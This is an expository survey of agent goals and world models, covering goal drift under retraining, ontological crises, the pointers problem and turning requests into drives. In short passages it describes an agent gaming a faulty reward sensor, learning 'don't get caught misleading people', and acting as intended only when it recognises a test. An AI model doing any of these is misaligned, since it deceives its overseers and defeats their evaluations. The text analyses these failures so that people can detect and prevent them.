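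The goals an agent trained on do not reliably limit what its knowledge could help it do. Letcher (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extracted a world model from an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the total future reward for each action in each state. The agent had learned only to reach positions in a simulated task called Reacher, but policies trained inside the extracted model performed almost as well as possible on goals about velocity.

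### Agents that act randomly or see only part of the world

Nayebi extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and do badly on some goals, as long as their average regret is low. The argument starts with a bet between two outcomes. If the better bet wins with probability 0.8 and the worse one with 0.2, an agent that chooses the worse one 8% of the time wins 75.2% of its bets, a relative loss of 6% from the best possible 80%. An assessor who observes the 6% loss can therefore calculate that the agent chooses wrongly 8% of the time. Across many such bets, low regret means the agent usually distinguishes likely from unlikely outcomes.

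When the agent sees only part of its environment, this argument also applies to its memory. If the right bet depends on which of the middle cells the bumper-only robot is in, the robot must remember enough of its recent moves to do well. The assessor still can't always recover the hidden dynamics, because different dynamics can produce the same observations.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using goals with only two subgoals. It defines those goals by the environment's real states, even though the agent sees only observations. If every state looked the same and the goals concerned only what the agent saw, the best policy wouldn't depend on the dynamics, so nobody could recover the dynamics from it.

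In all these results, agents need to distinguish between situations only when the difference affects whether they meet their goals. If no task has ever depended on whether the charger has power, a robot can excel at every task without representing power. The assessor then can't assume that the robot has the concept the intended goal requires.

### Models that cover only the agent's own habits

An agent's behaviour can also limit what its model covers. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that predicts the results of any action sequence from a "support-restricted" model, which covers only sequences the agent might carry out.

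In their example, a hidden coin shows 0 or 1. One action flips it again, another leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading. If the agent could leave the coin alone indefinitely, each reading would add evidence, and a complete model would need infinitely many states to represent every possible degree of belief. But this agent always flips the coin again after leaving it alone once or twice, so a model of what can happen under this behaviour needs only six states, one of which stands for "the agent never does this".

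The smaller model predicts the agent's normal life perfectly, but it can't predict what happens after a third wait in a row. The corridor model trained only on drives to the right had the same kind of gap. An assessor who uses such a model to study a new goal may need predictions about actions it doesn't cover.

*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found a related effect in robot data. The researchers trained the same type of dynamics model on two data sets, each with 200 expert demonstrations. One set also had 1,000 episodes from a partly trained policy, and the other had 1,000 from a fully trained policy. The partly trained policy tried a wider range of behaviour, and the model trained on its episodes, including failures, predicted new episodes more accurately on both tasks at all three prediction steps. An assessor should therefore ask which policy collected the data, as well as how accurate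 the model is.

### Comparing behaviour with internal representations

A robot that fails to reach its charger may have a different goal, or it may be wrong about where the charger is. To separate these explanations, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the actions and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model received a text map of a grid, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

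The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew and the walls became denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without a key.

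To examine how the model represents the grid internally, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. A probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It placed the model and the goal less than two cells from their true positions on average, but was poor at finding walls.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid. Many mistakes may come from a blurred picture of the grid rather than a different goal. But about 87% of moves were optimal in the real grid, so the decoded map explained the moves less well overall. Some matches would also happen by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good.

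A probe correctly predicted the model's next action 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Predictions of the first five actions together were right at most 7.3% of the time, so the evidence for long plans is weak.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used it, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, so the study doesn't establish that the decoded map guides the model's moves. The instructions also gave the goal square, so finding it in the model's internal activity doesn't show a preference for it. The useless key result, which came from the model's behaviour, is better evidence of what else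 attracts the model.

Another way to look inside an agent is to change one feature of a situation, keep everything else the same, and record how the agent's estimate of future reward changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this with an agent that plays Crafter, a survival game. They conclude that after long training, these estimates reflect a model of how the game works. An assessor could use the same method to check whether a robot's critic responds to the charger or to the end wall.

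### A test protocol

Before testing, the assessor should list every goal that fits the training data. The assessor should also stop the agent from learning, because the tests could otherwise change its preference. The tests should change one thing at a time. Pepper's changing maps altered many tiles at once, so they couldn't show which feature an agent was following. In the table below, the robot starts in cell 3 and the charger is in cell 5 unless the test changes them.

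| Step | Vary | Hold fixed | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The starting cell | Corridor, charger and controls | If the robot often fails to reach the charger, later failures may come from a lack of skill. |
| 2 | The charger's position: move it to cell 1 | Corridor, start and controls | Driving to cell 1 suggests that the robot follows the charger. Driving to cell 5 suggests a place or direction. Stopping or wandering suggests a lack of skill, or no goal that applies. |
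| 3 | The corridor's length: add two cells on the right | Charger in cell 1, start and controls | Stopping in cell 5 suggests a fixed position, and driving to cell 7 suggests the right-hand end. |
| 4 | The controls: swap left and right, and retrain only the dynamics model | Corridor, charger and stored preference | If the robot ends up in cell 1, its preference may be for pressing "right". Skip this step if the dynamics can't be retrained separately. |
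| 5 | Two objects in cells 1 and 5, such as a green charger and a red box | Corridor and start; repeat with the objects swapped | Consistent choices show which features attract the robot. If it always goes to the same side, it is following position. |
| 6 | A useless object that resembles part of the task, such as a charging cable | Everything else, with matched runs without the object | Detours show that something besides the intended goal attracts the robot. |
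| 7 | One feature of a recorded image, such as the charger's colour | The rest of the image and the robot's recent history | Changes in the reward model, critic or actor show which part responds to the feature. If they disagree, rely on behaviour. |
| 8 | The whole layout: search for levels with high regret | The robot's weights and the true goal | Skilled behaviour with high regret suggests a goal that the assessor hadn't listed. |

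In step 8, the assessor uses the search from minimax regret training as a test. The search needs a reasonable estimate of the best possible return in each level, or it may miss the worst cases, as ACCEL did in Keys and Chests.

The number of runs limits what an assessor can conclude from finding no failures. If a robot fails in 1% of situations, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of finding no failure, and 300 tests still have a 5% chance. These figures apply only to the kinds of situation the assessor samples, and they assume that the robot behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with a different internal goal might act as intended because doing so is useful to it. If the agent could recognise a test, the assessor should therefore also compare its test runs with unannounced recordings of its ordinary work.

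## Keeping a goal when the world model changes

If a goal is stored as a latent vector, retraining the encoder can make that vector stand for the wrong cell, even if the corridor and the robot's body stay the same. For example, each cell's code might be a single number, from 1 for cell 1 to 5 for cell 5, with 5 stored as the goal. If retraining reverses the codes, 5 now stands for cell 1, and the planner sends the robot there. A transition model retrained along with the encoder predicts equally well with the reversed codes, so an engineer who monitors only prediction error would not notice the problem.

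### What retraining does to a stored goal

Researchers have rarely measured this effect directly. The clearest evidence comes from *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026), which trained DreamerV3 agents on sequences of small grid-world tasks. After an agent had mastered one task, Nijjer froze its actor and trained the world model on the next. The agent's score on the old task fell from about 0.96 to 0, 0 and 0.07 in three runs. An actor is a policy rather than a goal, but both depend on the world model's latent codes. The test probably overstates the effect of the codes moving, though, because the world model had no recordings of the old task to train on and lost its old representations altogether.

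In the main experiments, the agents continued to train on all their recordings. The codes still drifted, but the reward predictor trained along with the encoder and adjusted to the drift. After four tasks, it distinguished rewarded from unrewarded steps on one early task about as well as when the agent had just learned that task. The actor still forgot the task, scoring between 0.25 and 0.51. An assessor could therefore find the old preference intact in an agent that no longer acts on it. Nijjer restored the behaviour without new experience by training the actor to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined attempts.

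### Freezing, re-encoding and translating

Most recent systems avoid the problem by freezing the encoder. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also froze the reward predictor and let only the dynamics predictor keep learning. In tests on eight changes to the dynamics of simulated tasks, prediction error fell by 83% on average over 500 episodes, and the mean of the best planning scores rose from 0.267 to 0.678. The gain had to come from better predictions, because the agent valued each latent state as before.

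But a frozen encoder can't learn to represent anything new. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) found in *AdaJEPA* that updating only the predictor worked less well when the colours, the lighting or the layout of a maze changed. Similarly, Si and Qin (2026) report in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* that holding old representations in place reduced drift but made later tasks harder to learn, both in image classifiers and in networks trained on cognitive tasks.

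AdaJEPA also updates the last layers of the encoder, but its goal is an image, which the planner can encode again after each update. For an agent like Pepper, a builder can save the images from its visits, encode them again, and recount them under the new codes. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that re-encodes its whole archive of stored behaviours each time its encoder changes.

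If re-encoding isn't practical, a builder can translate the old codes. In the mirrored corridor, the rule "new code = 6 − old code" turns the stored 5 into 1, which is the new code for cell 5. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applied this idea to probes that had stopped working after further training of the network they read. An affine map, which multiplies the codes by a matrix and adds a constant, restored the probes in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Fitting such a map requires both encoders' codes for the same inputs, so keeping the old encoder is useful. No map can separate cells 4 and 5 if the new encoder gives them the same code.

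### A fixed goal that still moves

The agent's effective goal can shift even if the encoder and the stored vector stay fixed. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, ran nine action sequences from the same simulated state and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. Part of the error, an offset b, was the same for every action. If we ignore the rest of the error,

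‖ẑ(a) − g‖ = ‖z⁺(a) − (g − b)‖

where ẑ(a) is the predicted outcome of action a, z⁺(a) is the real outcome and g is the stored goal. The planner minimises the left side, so it steers the robot towards g − b. If the corridor robot's predictor always adds 1 to the code, the robot stops in cell 4, because its model predicts that staying there will put it in cell 5.

In an object-pushing task, re-estimating the offset throughout each episode and subtracting it raised average success on two shapes from 37% to 56%. Reusing the previous episode's correction without updating it gave 31%, worse than no correction. In *SE-JEPA*, Lin, Tu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that success fell from 62% to 48% when an agent carried its adapted weights into the next episode. Their agent instead discards those weights, keeps the recordings and re-encodes them with the original encoder. A builder who lets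 an agent adapt as it works should therefore decide which corrections to discard at the end of an episode.

### Ontological crises

A new model may also divide the world up differently, so that it no longer contains the terms in which the agent's goal is stated. This is called an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a model based on quantum physics, the new model may contain no atoms as the old one described them.

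The proposed solution translates between finite models. Each model has a set of hidden states, a matrix Tˣ for each action x with the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A with the probabilities of each observation in each state. The utility function U scores only the states of the old model, O₀. A mapping φ assigns each state of the new model, O₁, a probability distribution over the states of O₀, and the new state's utility is the average of U under that distribution.

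To find φ, the procedure also needs a mapping in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. It looks for the pair that minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all the states. The first term compares two ways of predicting an action's result in the new model. One is to use the new model directly. The other is to translate the state into the old model, predict there and translate the result back. The second term compares the predicted observations, and the other two terms repeat both comparisons in the opposite direction.

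### From four cells to five

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. The first row of the table shows the utilities given by the best mapping found in ten runs of a simple search. The other rows apply the same mapping to two goals that de Blanc doesn't discuss.

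| Goal in the old model | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 4 (right-hand end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly, because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end. The cells in the middle of the corridor carry over less accurately. Moving right from new cell 3 always takes the agent to new cell 4, but the prediction that goes through the old model gives new cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and new cell 5 a probability of 0.50, because the old corridor was shorter. That prediction adds −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, to the total that the search minimises. Translating new cell 3 into the old model and back gives new cell 3 only 28% of the time.

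The third row also reflects a choice that nobody made deliberately. Old cell 3 was both the third cell from the left and the second from the right. The mapping gives more weight to new cell 4, the second from the right, but a designer who had put a charger in the third cell from the left would want new cell 3. The matrices contain no information about which description the designer had in mind.

### Where the mapping fails

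The mapping can be ambiguous. Suppose the old model has two versions of the charger's cell, one with power and one without. If both are equally likely when the robot arrives, and nothing it can see or do distinguishes them, a mapping that swaps them scores as well as the correct one. De Blanc deliberately ignores the labels on the states, so the label "with power" can't be used to choose between the two mappings.

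The search can also introduce error. It found several local optima, which are mappings that no small change improves, and settling on a worse one could give the agent a different goal. The procedure isn't practical for large models, and it assumes that the sensors and actions stay the same. De Blanc leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to future work.

The procedure also gives every new state a utility, even if the old goal has no sensible counterpart. A builder should check how much divergence remains after the search and look closely at new states that are split between several old ones. The scores of about 0.5 in the table are useful warnings, but a planner would treat them as ordinary utilities.

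### The pointers problem

The same difficulty arises when one agent tries to act on another's preferences. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains it using a simple Bayesian agent that stands in for a person. The agent has a causal model and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], where X is the set of variables in the model.

Most of these variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent, meaning that the agent infers them instead of observing them. The agent's utility depends on their actual values, not on its estimates. For example, people may want someone who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, though they will never find out. But a latent variable is part of a model and may not correspond to anything in the world. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what satisfying that preference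 would mean.

An AI system that tries to help a person by using that person's world model inherits the model's mistakes, but if it uses its own model, the variables in the person's utility function may not exist there. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in another model or in the world.

Watching a person's choices isn't enough to tell how their goal should carry over when the world model changes, because different goals can produce the same choices. Suppose one robot wants a charger that has power, and its model gives a charger a 0.9 probability of having power if its lamp is lit and 0.2 if it isn't. Another robot cares only about lamps, and values lit ones at 0.9 and unlit ones at 0.2. The two robots make the same choices. If both then learn that the lamp is decorative and that a hum indicates power, the first robot starts listening for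 the hum and the second still looks for lit lamps.

Asking people to rank outcomes can also mislead an AI, because people judge only what they are shown. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but they miss killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people mainly want mass killings to stay out of the news.

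### Objections and a partial answer

A capable AI may understand perfectly well what people mean by their words, but its designer still has to make its preference refer to the intended concept rather than to something that merely accompanied it in training. One objection to using a general formula to replace a concept that turns out to be empty is that an AI could instead learn how people would want to revise their preferences, since they have often given up beliefs that mattered to them. This is a sensible way to handle a concept like ghosts, but the AI then has to represent people's standards for revision correctly, and those standards also depend on latent variables.

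In a review of the essay, Kosoy notes how similar the problem is to de Blanc's and objects that a person's world model isn't fixed, because people learn. Kosoy suggests starting with a rough model that contains only what the goal refers to. Every detailed hypothesis the agent might later adopt must come with an interpretation ι, which maps each state s of the hypothesis to a state of the rough model. The reward for s is then r(ι(s)).

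In the corridor example, the rough model could contain "charging" and "not charging". The four-cell and five-cell hypotheses would each specify which of their states count as charging, so the robot could switch between them without translating its goal. This fixes the goal's meaning in advance, but the agent can't adopt a hypothesis that doesn't fit the rough model. Two hypotheses may also predict the same observations but give them different interpretations, and Kosoy leaves open what an agent can learn in that case.

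Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is guaranteed to translate from one agent's world model to another's. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, and each has a latent variable that explains everything the two parts have in common, a condition called mediation. The first agent can guarantee that the second agent's variable determines its own if and only if the first agent's variable is also redundant, meaning that either part alone is enough to work out the variable's value.

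Whether the charger has power would qualify if the robot could learn it from either the lamp or the battery reading alone, and if, once the robot knew it, neither gave any further information about the other. If only the battery reading revealed it, there would be no guarantee. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions, because any sizeable portion of the gas reveals it and, once it is known, distant portions are nearly independent. De Blanc's temperature goal could therefore survive the change of physics, as long as both theories predict the same measurements.

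The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The two batches usually have the same majority, heads or tails. The theorem guarantees that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

The main limitation for a builder is that the two models have to agree on the observations. Engineers often replace a model because it predicted something badly, and the guarantee doesn't cover the part of the world that the old model got wrong. Many concepts that people care about may not meet the conditions either. A builder can still use the theorem to choose between goals, by preferring one that several independent sensors can each confirm.

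### Updating desires too much or too little

Even with a perfect translation, the designers have to decide whether the agent should keep learning what to want. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) asks whether the designers of a future AI should at some point switch off the rule that updates its desires after each reward. The world model would have to keep learning, because otherwise the AI couldn't get anything important done.

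If the updating rule keeps running, the desires fit the reward more and more closely, even where the reward is wrong. Suppose the corridor robot's reward comes from a sensor that detects current between its charging contacts, and a loose battery in cell 2 can also trigger the sensor. A robot that touches the battery a few times will learn to want it. Byrnes calls this specification gaming, also known as reward hacking.

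If the updates stop, the robot keeps whatever desires it has at that point, which may depend on chance events early in training. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with concept extrapolation, which means extending an old concept to cases it doesn't settle. The robot's concept of a charger might combine a socket, a green lamp and a battery that fills up. If the building later gets wireless charging pads and a dummy charger for display, each matches only part of the concept. The robot might choose between them almost at random, or form new concepts that it has no desire for.

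Stopping at the right moment would work if the agent learned the intended desire first and the flaws in the reward later. Byrnes doubts this order is typical. An agent trained to be honest probably learns "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because the reward depends directly on getting caught. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire. One commenter on the essay points out that an agent can also have both problems at once.

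### Can a middle course avoid both problems?

Designers could find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the agent, give it a very high value and prevent other desires from outweighing it. The desire then doesn't depend on a reward the agent could game, but the concept itself may change as the agent learns. This is the same problem as the stale goal vector, except that a concept like human flourishing is harder to check than the position of a charger.

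The agent could also protect its desires from the updating rule, as a person might avoid cigarettes to keep from becoming addicted, but this helps only if the desires are already good.

The most promising option is to update desires only when the signal is trustworthy. Byrnes thinks human compassion works partly like this. On this account, the brain adjusts its sense of when another person is involved only while somebody is physically present, but applies that sense to absent people too. Compassion therefore doesn't fade just because mistreating absent people brings no immediate penalty. The corridor robot could likewise learn from its current sensor only when a separate meter confirms that the battery is filling up. It would then learn nothing from the loose battery in cell 2, unless it also found a way to make the meter give a false reading. This reduces gaming, but when the dummy charger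 arrives, the robot still has to extend its old concept to it until it gets a trustworthy signal.

A designer could also choose a goal so precise that it needs no extrapolation. Byrnes knows of no concept that is precise in every possible future, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful enough to protect society from other dangerous AIs. The requirements are much lower for a small robot, and "battery above 80%" is probably adequate for one that can only drive along a corridor.

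Nijjer's reward predictor suggests another way to keep the goal, by retraining the preference on old, checked examples whenever the encoder changes and adding new rewards only after review. The agent can then keep up with its changing codes without learning from a reward it has begun to exploit. Nijjer's experiments don't test this directly, because the agents received new rewards for new tasks. This method also wouldn't solve concept extrapolation, because the old examples contain no wireless pads.

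No middle course seems to escape both problems completely. To judge a truly new case, the agent needs information about what people want there. It could get this from a new signal, which it may game, or from the old concept, which may not settle the question. Some readers are more optimistic because language models often extend moral ideas sensibly to unfamiliar situations. Byrnes agrees that 2025 language models are basically fine, but he credits this mainly to their imitation of human writing and expects the influence of that imitation to shrink as reinforcement learning grows.

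A builder can still reduce both problems by translating the goal and revising it in separate steps. When the model changes, software can translate the goal using saved observations and the old encoder. A person should review any change to what the agent values, starting with the new states that the translation splits between old ones.

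## Connecting an agent's own goals to human purposes

A robot that sets its own goals can learn many skills that nobody needs. Left alone in a kitchen, it may get good at opening drawers and knocking spoons off the counter but still be unable to put the fruit away. Researchers call such a robot an open-ended learner because it keeps finding new goals and skills, often by seeking novelty. It would lose that ability to find new goals if its owner dictated all of them, but an owner with no influence over the goals would have as little control as Pepper's designers.

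One compromise is to steer which objects a robot practises with. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) describes a robot that converts a spoken request to text and identifies the objects around it. A language model picks the objects relevant to the request, and the robot explores mainly with those. If somebody asks it to tidy the fruit, it practises with the apples and the basket instead of the spoons. It could still practise throwing the apples across the room, so it also needs a way to rank outcomes.

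### Purposes, desires and state-goals

The purpose framework of Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues separates what a person wants from how a robot achieves it in a particular domain, meaning an environment together with the robot's body. A purpose is what a person wants the robot to learn, do or avoid, described independently of any domain. The robot represents the purpose internally as a desire, which should also be independent of the domain. In each domain, the robot then has to find the state-goal, the set of physical states that fulfils the desire there.

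In this framework, needs are desires that the designer builds into the robot, such as a charged battery, undamaged wheels, human company and a more accurate world model. The robot learns other desires, called missions, while it operates. Most missions represent a person's purpose, but the robot may also create missions that help with other desires.

Each purpose has its own space, whose dimensions are the quantities the person cares about. The purpose "one to three fruits in a container" needs only one dimension, the number of fruits in the container. A utility function u scores each point in the space, and the purpose is the set P⁺ of points whose utility isn't 0. Here u could be 1 for one, two or three fruits and 0 for any other number.

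The person and the robot each connect physical states to these abstract spaces through what they observe:

person: state s → observation q → purpose point p

robot: state s → observation o → mission point m

An alignment function a assigns a purpose point to each mission point. The robot's mission is then

M⁺ = {m : a(m) ∈ P⁺}

and each point in it inherits the utility of its purpose point, u(m) = u(a(m)). Following the arrows backwards gives the goals in a domain. The person's goal there is every observation q that leads to a point in P⁺, and the state-goal is every state s that produces such an observation. The robot's state-goal follows from M⁺ in the same way.

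The purpose, the desire and the state-goal form a triangular alignment. People and robots have different sensors, so their observations of success can't match directly, but both sets of observations should correspond to the same physical states. If they agree on only some of those states, the robot may still be useful.

When a person's purpose is to avoid something, the points to avoid have negative utility. P⁺ still includes them, because it contains every point whose utility isn't 0. If a robot uses the framework's suggested reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, it would earn 1 for doing what the person wanted it to avoid. A builder can prevent this by using the utility itself as the reward.

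### One purpose in two domains

In the framework's example, one domain has apples and a basket, and the other has pears and a carry-bag. To complete the example, suppose the robot counts fruit by weighing the container's contents, and that an apple weighs 150 g and a pear 200 g.

| | Apples and basket | Pears and carry-bag |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One to three fruits in a container | One to three fruits in a container |
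| Person's goal | Seeing one to three apples in the basket | Seeing one to three pears in the bag |
| Robot's mission | A count of 1, 2 or 3 | A count of 1, 2 or 3 |
| Robot's goal | A reading of 150, 300 or 450 g | A reading of 200, 400 or 600 g |
| State-goal | One to three apples in the basket | One to three pears in the bag |

The robot's goal has to change between domains even though its mission stays the same. Suppose it learned in the first domain to count fruit by dividing their total weight by 150 g and rounding to the nearest whole number. It then counts three pears as four and takes one out. With 50 g plums, the same rule accepts any number from two to ten.

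The framework suggests measuring how much the two sets of states overlap, for example by dividing the number of states that both the person and the robot accept by the number that at least one accepts. This gives 2/3 for the pears and 2/10 for the plums.

In this example, the robot has the right mission but connects it to the wrong states, which is a grounding problem. An alignment problem arises when the mission itself is wrong. In one of the framework's scenarios, a person says "Robot: well done!" when the robot has fulfilled a purpose. If the person praises it only for red apples, it may learn to want one to three red objects in a container, or just to want praise. A builder who can read the robot's count can tell the two problems apart. The grounding is wrong if the robot counts three pears as four, but the mission is wrong if it counts them correctly and still isn't satisfied.

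Even with the right goal, the robot has to acquire the skill to reach it, through reinforcement learning or planning.

### Choosing between desires

A robot with several desires also needs a way to choose between them. The framework allows a soft trade-off, which multiplies the utility of each desire by its priority. In its example of an energy need, the utility of being on a charger is 1 minus the battery level. If this need has a priority of 1, and a fruit delivery has a utility of 1 and a priority of 0.5, the robot charges when its battery is below 0.5 and delivers fruit when it is above.

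Under the framework, an owner should respond to changed circumstances by adjusting the priorities and leaving the utility functions alone, such as by raising the priority of safety when children are around. But a soft trade-off can also go wrong. Suppose bumping into somebody has utility −1 and priority 1, and making a delivery has utility 1. If an impatient owner raises the delivery's priority to 2, the delivery is worth 2 − 1 = 1 overall, even if it involves pushing past a child.

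A hard hierarchy prevents this, because the robot has to satisfy the safety need fully before any other desire influences it. But if there is always some risk while people are at home, the robot may never do anything. The builder could instead require the risk to stay below a limit, but then somebody has to choose the limit.

The framework includes proofs of the conditions under which alignment holds, but its scenarios are hypothetical. Experiments have so far covered only parts of the framework.

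### Turning a request into drives

In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) use language models to turn what a person says into drives. A drive is a number that measures how urgent a mission is. It is 0 when the robot has fulfilled the mission and rises as the robot gets further from fulfilling it.

The first language model receives the request, sometimes with a description of a picture that shows the intended result. It rewrites the request as a precise instruction and asks the user questions until they confirm the instruction is right. A second model breaks the instruction into missions, each with a weight, and a third writes a formula for each mission's drive in terms of what the robot can perceive. The robot also has a built-in need for alignment, which makes it seek clarification. The language models don't control the robot's movements, and it still has to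 discover for itself how to reduce its drives.

The researchers wrote 15 vague requests for each of three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders by size. They compared each rewritten instruction with an ideal one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical meanings and 0 for unrelated ones. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. When the user answered no questions, adding a picture raised the scores, significantly in two of the three tasks. Answering questions raised them more, and scores were then consistently high with or without a picture. The picture still saved time by reducing the average number of question rounds from 4.5 to 3.

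Cosine similarity can miss important mistakes. Two instructions that differ only in "left" and "right" would probably score close to 1. The ideal instructions also contained labels such as "object2" and positions on the table, so a rewritten instruction could score higher by adopting the same format.

An expert then checked the missions and drives. Missions were valid much more often when users had answered questions. For the apples and the sorting task, the drives were nearly as good as those from the ideal instructions, but for stacking, 6 of 15 sets failed. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute most of the failures to instructions that were still ambiguous. When they ran an ambiguous instruction several times, they often got different drives, whereas a clear one gave essentially the same drives each time. They suggest that a robot could treat such differences as a reason to ask more questions.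 This wouldn't catch a misunderstanding that produces the same wrong drives every time.

### Drives that are valid separately

The ideal instruction for the apples was to put the red one on the right half of the table, where x is above 0.5, and the green one on the left half. The system produced two drives for the red apple:

in hand: |gripper − 1| + |x_hand − x_red| + |y_hand − y_red|

on the right: max(0, 0.5 − x_red)

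The gripper value is 1 when the robot is holding something. The green apple has a matching "in hand" drive, and its other drive is max(0, x_green − 0.5). The four missions have weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which reflect the order of the steps.

Each formula measures what its label describes, but the total isn't lowest when the table is sorted. When both apples are in place and the hand is empty, each "in hand" drive is still at least 1. All four drives fall almost to 0 if the robot presses the apples together at the middle of the table, x = 0.5, and keeps hold of them. A robot that minimised the weighted sum would therefore end up holding both apples there instead of sorting them.

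A robot that works through the missions in order can avoid this, but then the task depends on the order as well as on the drives. The expert assessed the missions as a set but checked the drive formulas one by one. A builder should also search for states in which all the drives are low at once, and check that a person would accept them.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the whole system on a robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently reached the goal in three or four iterations, close to the practical minimum. The drives gave it useful guidance, but the test covered only one purpose and one robot.

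### Reading a plan before the robot acts

Language can also help people find out what a robot's world model predicts. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) presents Somniloquy, which adds to DreamerV3 a neural network that translates a sequence of latent states into a sentence. Because the network translates predicted states as well as actions, it can describe what the robot predicts will happen to its surroundings. If a robot plans to wipe a table, for example, its owner might want to know what it predicts will happen to the glasses on the table.

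To train the translator, Barker and Leonetti wrote a narrator for each simulated environment, a program that describes what happened using the simulator's true states. The translator learns to produce the same description from the latent states alone, so the agent doesn't need the narrator after training. By default, the world model is also trained to reduce translation errors, which tends to make its latent states easier to translate.

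To test a translation, the researchers had the agent carry out its 16-step plan and compared the translation with the narrator's description of what happened. They scored the match from 0 to 1 with BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of one to four words. Translations scored consistently well in Crafter, and somewhat lower and less steadily in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated home. Letting translation errors influence the world model there also seemed to improve the agent's task performance.

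In another environment, teleporters sent the agent to random places. Barker and Leonetti translated 30 imagined plans from each starting state and compared the frequency of each outcome with its true probability. The frequencies matched the probabilities only approximately.

### How far to trust a translation

A translation can contain a serious mistake and still get a high BLEU-4 score. Suppose the correct description is "the robot moves right twice and stops on the charger", but the translation says "cat" instead of "charger". It still scores 0.88 because nine of the ten words and most of the longer word sequences match. A builder should therefore count mistakes about important things, such as people, medicines and fragile objects, before using translations to approve plans.

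Barker and Leonetti point out that a mismatch may come from the translator or from the world model. A translation can describe the agent's plan perfectly and still be wrong about what will happen if the model predicted wrongly. One test is to translate the latent states that the encoder infers from real images after the plan has run. If those translations are correct and the translation of the plan was not, the prediction is the more likely cause. But the translator could also be less reliable on imagined states, as Singh's learned cost was with one predictor.

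A translator can describe only the kinds of things its narrator described. If the narrator never mentioned carpets, the translation of a plan to carry red wine across a carpet would leave the carpet out. Within each Crafter run, all episodes took place in the same world, so the results don't show how well a translator works in a new one. A translation also describes what the agent expects to do over the next 16 steps but not why.

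### Setting a task in words

Somniloquy can also turn a sentence into a goal. The agent imagines a sequence of states and receives the reward

R(sₜ) = 1 if the translation of s₀…sₜ contains the goal and the translation of s₀…sₜ₋₁ does not, and 0 otherwise

In the corridor, a robot with the goal "reached the charger" would get a reward of 1 at the imagined step where those words first appear. The imagined episode then ends, so later moves get no reward.

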